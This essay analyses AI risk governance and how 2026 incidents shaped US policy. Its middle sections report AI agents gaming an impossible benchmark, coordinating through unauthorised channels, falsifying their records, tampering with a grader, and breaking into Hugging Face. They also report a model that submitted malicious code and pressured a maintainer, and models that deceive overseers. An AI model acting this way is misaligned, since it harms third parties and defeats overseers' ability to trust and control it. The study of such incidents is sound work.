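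*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) finds that companies almost universally put CBRN threats in their highest risk class. OpenAI's highest class also includes hacking and self-improvement, so companies don't necessarily all rank CBRN first. The tests for weapons are far from ideal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* cites a review of companies' reports on their models, in which no report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

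Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call the planned safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies typically list research questions instead of describing measures. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework.

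Most companies also scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. They start from fixed categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks, and few say how they would notice a danger outside those categories. This is better evidence of a blind spot than a low number of mentions, because it concerns how companies search for threats rather than how they rank known ones.

Precedents from other industries seem to help the best companies more than the typical one. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 75% for governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, and 28% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that people are still developing. But the median scores were 20% for governance and 17% for risk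 analysis, so most companies had hardly used the precedents.

### Whether familiar threats took the space

Weapons and cyberattacks clearly rank above loss of control in US federal documents, in CAISI's instructions and in most company frameworks, but not in the European code or SB 53. It is less clear whether they rank too high. The expert ratings suggest the gap in federal documents is too wide, but a company may reasonably set stricter thresholds for a danger it can measure.

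None of the counts shows crowding out. They mostly describe a single date, and a document can cover a familiar threat such as anthrax without leaving out a novel one such as self-copying. The available evidence on change points the other way. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added sections on misalignment, self-copying or manipulation to their frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, has thresholds for misalignment as well as for CBRN and cyberattacks.

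OpenAI is a partial exception. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive outside the company's control. The 2025 version replaced this with self-improvement and moved self-copying to the list of abilities to study. But it also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list and stopped tracking persuasion, so the revision didn't simply favour familiar threats over novel ones.

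OpenAI's criteria explain the changes better. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Net new" means that AI must enable something people can't already do, which favours novel threats. But the requirement that a risk be measurable favours threats that already have tests. A new danger that is hard to measure therefore doesn't qualify, however much money the company has for testing.

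Crowding out is more likely at CAISI, because it has a limited staff and the government told it what to concentrate on. To check, a researcher would need to know how many people worked on loss of control before and after June 2025, and what those people did next. If they moved to cybersecurity or biosecurity, familiar threats displaced the novel one. If they left and CAISI did not replace them, a change of government may have reduced the work even if no other threat displaced it.

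## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 changed the agenda

Until July 2026, people who warned about loss of control could point to experiments and scenarios but hardly any real incidents. Then agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. By the end of September, the Senate had held a hearing on "rogue AI", and President Trump had signed a safety accord with six technology companies. This is the best test so far of whether a visible event can move an unprecedented threat up the agenda, but the incident's effect is hard to isolate because attention was already growing.

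### Before July

By mid-2026, AI safety campaigners had counted 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) who had publicly discussed loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. That was about 7% of Congress, up from a handful of members in early 2023. The count apparently comes from a tracker run by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

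The network also helps bring about the statements it counts. Its president of government affairs, Mark Beall, testified at a House hearing in 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling him that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. Beall also spoke at a roundtable in April 2026, where Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Representative Min's office.

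The 2025 hearing was an example of issue linkage. The committee called it to discuss competition with China, under the title "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to an observer quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the senior Democrat opened it with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a rogue AI army.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post, applied a stricter test than whether members of Congress had discussed AGI, and found only about 20 who took it seriously. At least two of them worried about losing a race to China, not about losing control of AGI. Its author had one AI model search for each member's statements and another score them, and warned that the results were subjective and noisy.

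The campaigners also say that their count doubles roughly every five and a half months, but that can't be true of the whole period. If the handful in early 2023 was five members, the count doubled about every 13 months on average, so the faster pace must be recent. Judging what July changed depends on which trend is used. From 39 members at the end of June, the count would reach about 73 by the end of November on the fast trend and about 50 on the slow one. If the true figure were 60, the incident would seem to have sped up growth compared with the slow trend, but growth would have slowed compared with the fast one.

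The White House had also begun to change course. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that an administration committed to freeing AI from government constraints was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The administration was responding to a new class of models that could find security flaws very quickly, above all Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces an executive order in June and an unpublished voluntary framework in August to the announcement of Mythos in April. Officials were already paying more attention to powerful models, but mainly because of what hackers might do with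 them.

### What the agents did

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account of the July incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal system. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

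Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic grader to check the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way, so they spent much of their later effort making the cheating look legitimate or tampering with the grading. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

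Parts of this have no close counterpart in an ordinary computer intrusion. Agents divided up the work, and one handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents joined the attack even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. They also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and did so in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only in small trials. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

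The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them because each was so long. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved but provides little evidence of how well the company managed them.

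The break-in was probably a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, since it did limited harm and OpenAI could still end the agents' runs. Loss of control in the stricter sense has still not happened, but there has now been a near miss, which can substitute for a precedent.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, House members complained that Anthropic had failed to notice for months. In August Meta became the third large developer to disclose such a breach. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) links it to an outside contractor's mistake that gave the model internet access.

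Two more disclosures followed in October, too late to explain what happened in Washington in September. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) described a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

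### From a resignation to an accord

OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, and the independent investigation appeared on 26 August. The rush in Congress began only after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

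On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company the same day to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules.

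Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also acknowledged grave dangers. Some outside experts thought a catastrophe likely without better safeguards, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said existential risk got more media hype than its likelihood justified.

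Republican leaders resisted new rules. On 14 September Trump called the issue a "hoax", and the next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether negotiators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

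On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation Washington's response to the incidents. The pact mentions future laws only vaguely.

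Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day. Hawley said that Altman had declined to appear. Chris Painter, the president of METR, described the attack, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators that such incidents were "warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Several senators worried that slowing AI development would help China. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

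Governments kept returning to the subject that autumn. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, Trump said that both wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

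A week later California sued OpenAI. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). On 3 December Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that, to carry out the White House accord, the six companies had agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

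### Statements, duties, staff and money

A threat can get heavy news coverage for weeks without leading to any new duties. The table sorts the main responses by legal force and shows whether each one covers more than agents breaking into computers.

| Response | Legal force | Main demand | Goes beyond hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight | Partly, because companies must monitor "alignment" |
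| Private suit against OpenAI | Could lead to a court order | Keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers | No |
| California's suit | Could lead to a court order | Hold OpenAI responsible for inadequate safeguards | Depends on which safeguards the court considers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed law | Energy Department tests of advanced AI | Yes, it names loss of control |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Proposed law | A "kill switch" and government power to order a shutdown | Yes |
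| US–China talks | Political statements | Guardrails that neither side has specified | Yes, in very general terms |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | Possibly, but it sets no common limits on risk |

Most of the measures that a court could soon enforce concern unauthorised access or poor safeguards, while the measures that clearly address loss of control are proposals or political statements. The strongest legal duties on loss of control, in California's SB 53 and under the European Union's AI Act, date from before July.

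The Senate once treated a familiar threat and a novel one differently. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, while his bill on cybersecurity in health care passed. The bills had the same sponsor and went before the same senators, but familiarity is only one possible reason for the difference, because the AI safety bill also threatened a richer industry and the president opposed it.

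The new staff will mostly work for the companies. An internal safety team is a real commitment if it hires people or gains the power to stop a project, but most companies that develop advanced models already had safety staff, and some could meet the deadline by renaming a department. The measures also include little, if any, public money. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but ABC News reports that Congress did little to follow up.

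Congress also has no office for the threat. Senator Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and Solender found wide support for the idea among Democrats, although some feared that it would take work from existing committees. One senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still liked the proposal, saying it would be "a waste" for an existing committee's staff to learn so much about AI when a new panel could do the work. This is good evidence that it matters who is responsible for a threat, because a committee may neglect one that it expects somebody else to take on. In November, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) still argued for such a body.

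### Hacking or loss of control

Most officials used existing categories. In his letter to Altman, Hawley called the attack an "AI hacking incident" and asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). His hearing was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", and liability was the main theme of Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On the eve of the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems.

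These categories fit part of the incident well, because it involved entering Hugging Face's computers without permission, and the victim needs a remedy whatever the agents were trying to do. Critics also have a point that the word "rogue" can excuse the managers. But the law fits poorly on the question of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when a system acts on its own. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain serious harms even if nobody can show that it was careless.

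Strict liability would give a company a reason to study its agents' behaviour as well as its network security. But liability works only if the company survives to pay and somebody can trace the harm to its system, and neither is certain after a large-scale loss of control.

A good deal of the same hearing was about ordinary cybersecurity. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told senators about an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker to the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The attacker was using AI as a tool, so the case did not involve a loss of control. Gaudette asked for better information sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. These requests would be sensible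 even if no AI agent had ever misbehaved.

Other witnesses focused on the unfamiliar risks. Hobbhahn described models that knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He recommended independent tests throughout a model's development and asked companies to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. When Gallego asked how far away AI was from communicating in ways people can't follow, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen reasoning like that in an OpenAI model. Three of the five witnesses Liu quotes came from organisations that study misaligned AI, and a hearing purely about cybersecurity would be unlikely to have invited them.

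The label affects which remedies people look for. If OpenAI had isolated its agents perfectly in July, many of them would still have had impossible tasks and would probably still have looked for ways to fool the grader. Hugging Face would have been safe, and Congress might never have heard about the behavior. Better isolation removes the visible harm but leaves the tendency that led to it. As part of its response to its October findings, Anthropic similarly suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't make a model less inclined to work around a restriction.

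The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Britain's institute did some work of this kind on its own incident. Its staff replayed the test, told the model that its target was a real, unconnected person, and found that it attacked just as often, which no security audit would have shown.

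The White House accord is ambiguous on this point. Its text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment. Monitoring during training matters because an unreleased internal model carried out most of the July attack, and a rule that applied only at release would have missed it. But the accord ties this monitoring to "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the only misbehaviour it names is hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". It might not cover an agent that lied to its overseers or quietly resisted being switched off but stayed on its own company's computers.

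The auditors' task is also narrower than some reports suggest. In the quoted text, they assess whether the companies' controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, whereas The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could find that every monitor works without judging whether the model is safe. The minimum standards due in January could close this gap if they specify tests for deception or resistance to oversight.

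The hacking incidents did bring loss of control into the discussion. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes lawmakers' growing concern about developers losing control of their models to the recent cyber incidents. Advocates had similarly used the Oklahoma City bombing to draw attention to computer security. So far, the change has mostly been in vocabulary. The measures with legal force or fixed deadlines specify the familiar threat, hacking, much better than the unfamiliar one, loss of control.

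There is no sign that loss of control gained this attention at the expense of familiar threats. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the health-care cybersecurity bill moved forward. Attention to familiar and novel threats seems to have risen together.

### Other explanations

The incident is only one of several things that could have moved the agenda, and the timing suggests it was not the sole cause. The September rush in Congress came about two months after the attack and almost two weeks after the detailed investigation. Coxon's post set off more activity in three days than the break-in had in the weeks since OpenAI disclosed it. In Birkland's definition, policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event almost simultaneously. Here the basic facts came out in July, the most striking details in late August, and the warnings about what they meant in September.

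The warnings probably would not have changed the agenda without the incident either. When hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction in May 2023, they had no comparable case to cite. In September 2026 Hawley could cite both Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face attack in the same letter. One of the investigators, who works on such risks for a living, was still surprised by the attack and called it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the resignation and the break-in had not both happened, people might have seen the first as one person's opinion or the second as one company's security problem.

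Rising AI capability would have drawn attention even without the attack. The government's testing agreements and the June order came before the attack, and both responded to models that were good at hacking. The same hacking ability made the attack possible, so the attack's effect on the agenda is hard to separate from the effect of rising capability.

Lobbying pushed in both directions. Advocates had spent years talking to members of Congress and had bills ready. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. A voluntary accord suited an industry that wanted to show concern without accepting penalties, but donations alone don't explain why the accord was voluntary, because some AI company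 leaders were publicly asking for a slowdown.

The midterm elections of 3 November gave politicians a reason to talk about AI but little time to legislate. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. On 11 September the House had only four working days left before the election. Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres, whose electricity use had annoyed voters in many places. The House calendar therefore had room for a familiar, local complaint about AI but not for loss of control. Johnson opposed wider regulation anyway, so we cannot conclude that the data-centre bill displaced it.

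In Kingdon's terms, the problem had become vivid and specialists had solutions, but the politics stream did not join them. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut" by 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post. The White House, which could act without a vote, produced the accord instead. Trump went from calling the issue a hoax to signing a safety pact in 15 days, probably too fast for new evidence about AI to be the reason.

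Researchers could separate some of these causes by counting how often members of Congress mentioned loss of control, hacking and other AI risks each week in 2026. A jump in late July would point to the incident, a jump only after 8 September would point to the warnings, and a steady climb from April would point to capability. If mentions of loss of control fell sharply after 3 November, the election would explain more of the rise than the agents' actions would.

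### Why it is too early to tell

By early December, fewer than five months had passed since the attack. The first deadlines under the accord had not arrived, and neither lawsuit had yet established what a developer owes the victims of its agents. Bills that Congress does not pass by the start of January expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Federal agencies get their money a year at a time, so a decision to fund work on loss of control in response to the incident might not appear in a budget until late 2027.

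Early attention is also a poor guide to how long it will last. After floods in American communities, flood insurance coverage rose, then took about nine years to return to its earlier level. In the first few months, nobody could have told whether the increase would last. The White House post for health security came and went with each outbreak and each new president. A better sign of lasting change would be an office with its own budget that still tested models for deception and resistance to shutdown after a year without an attack by an AI agent.
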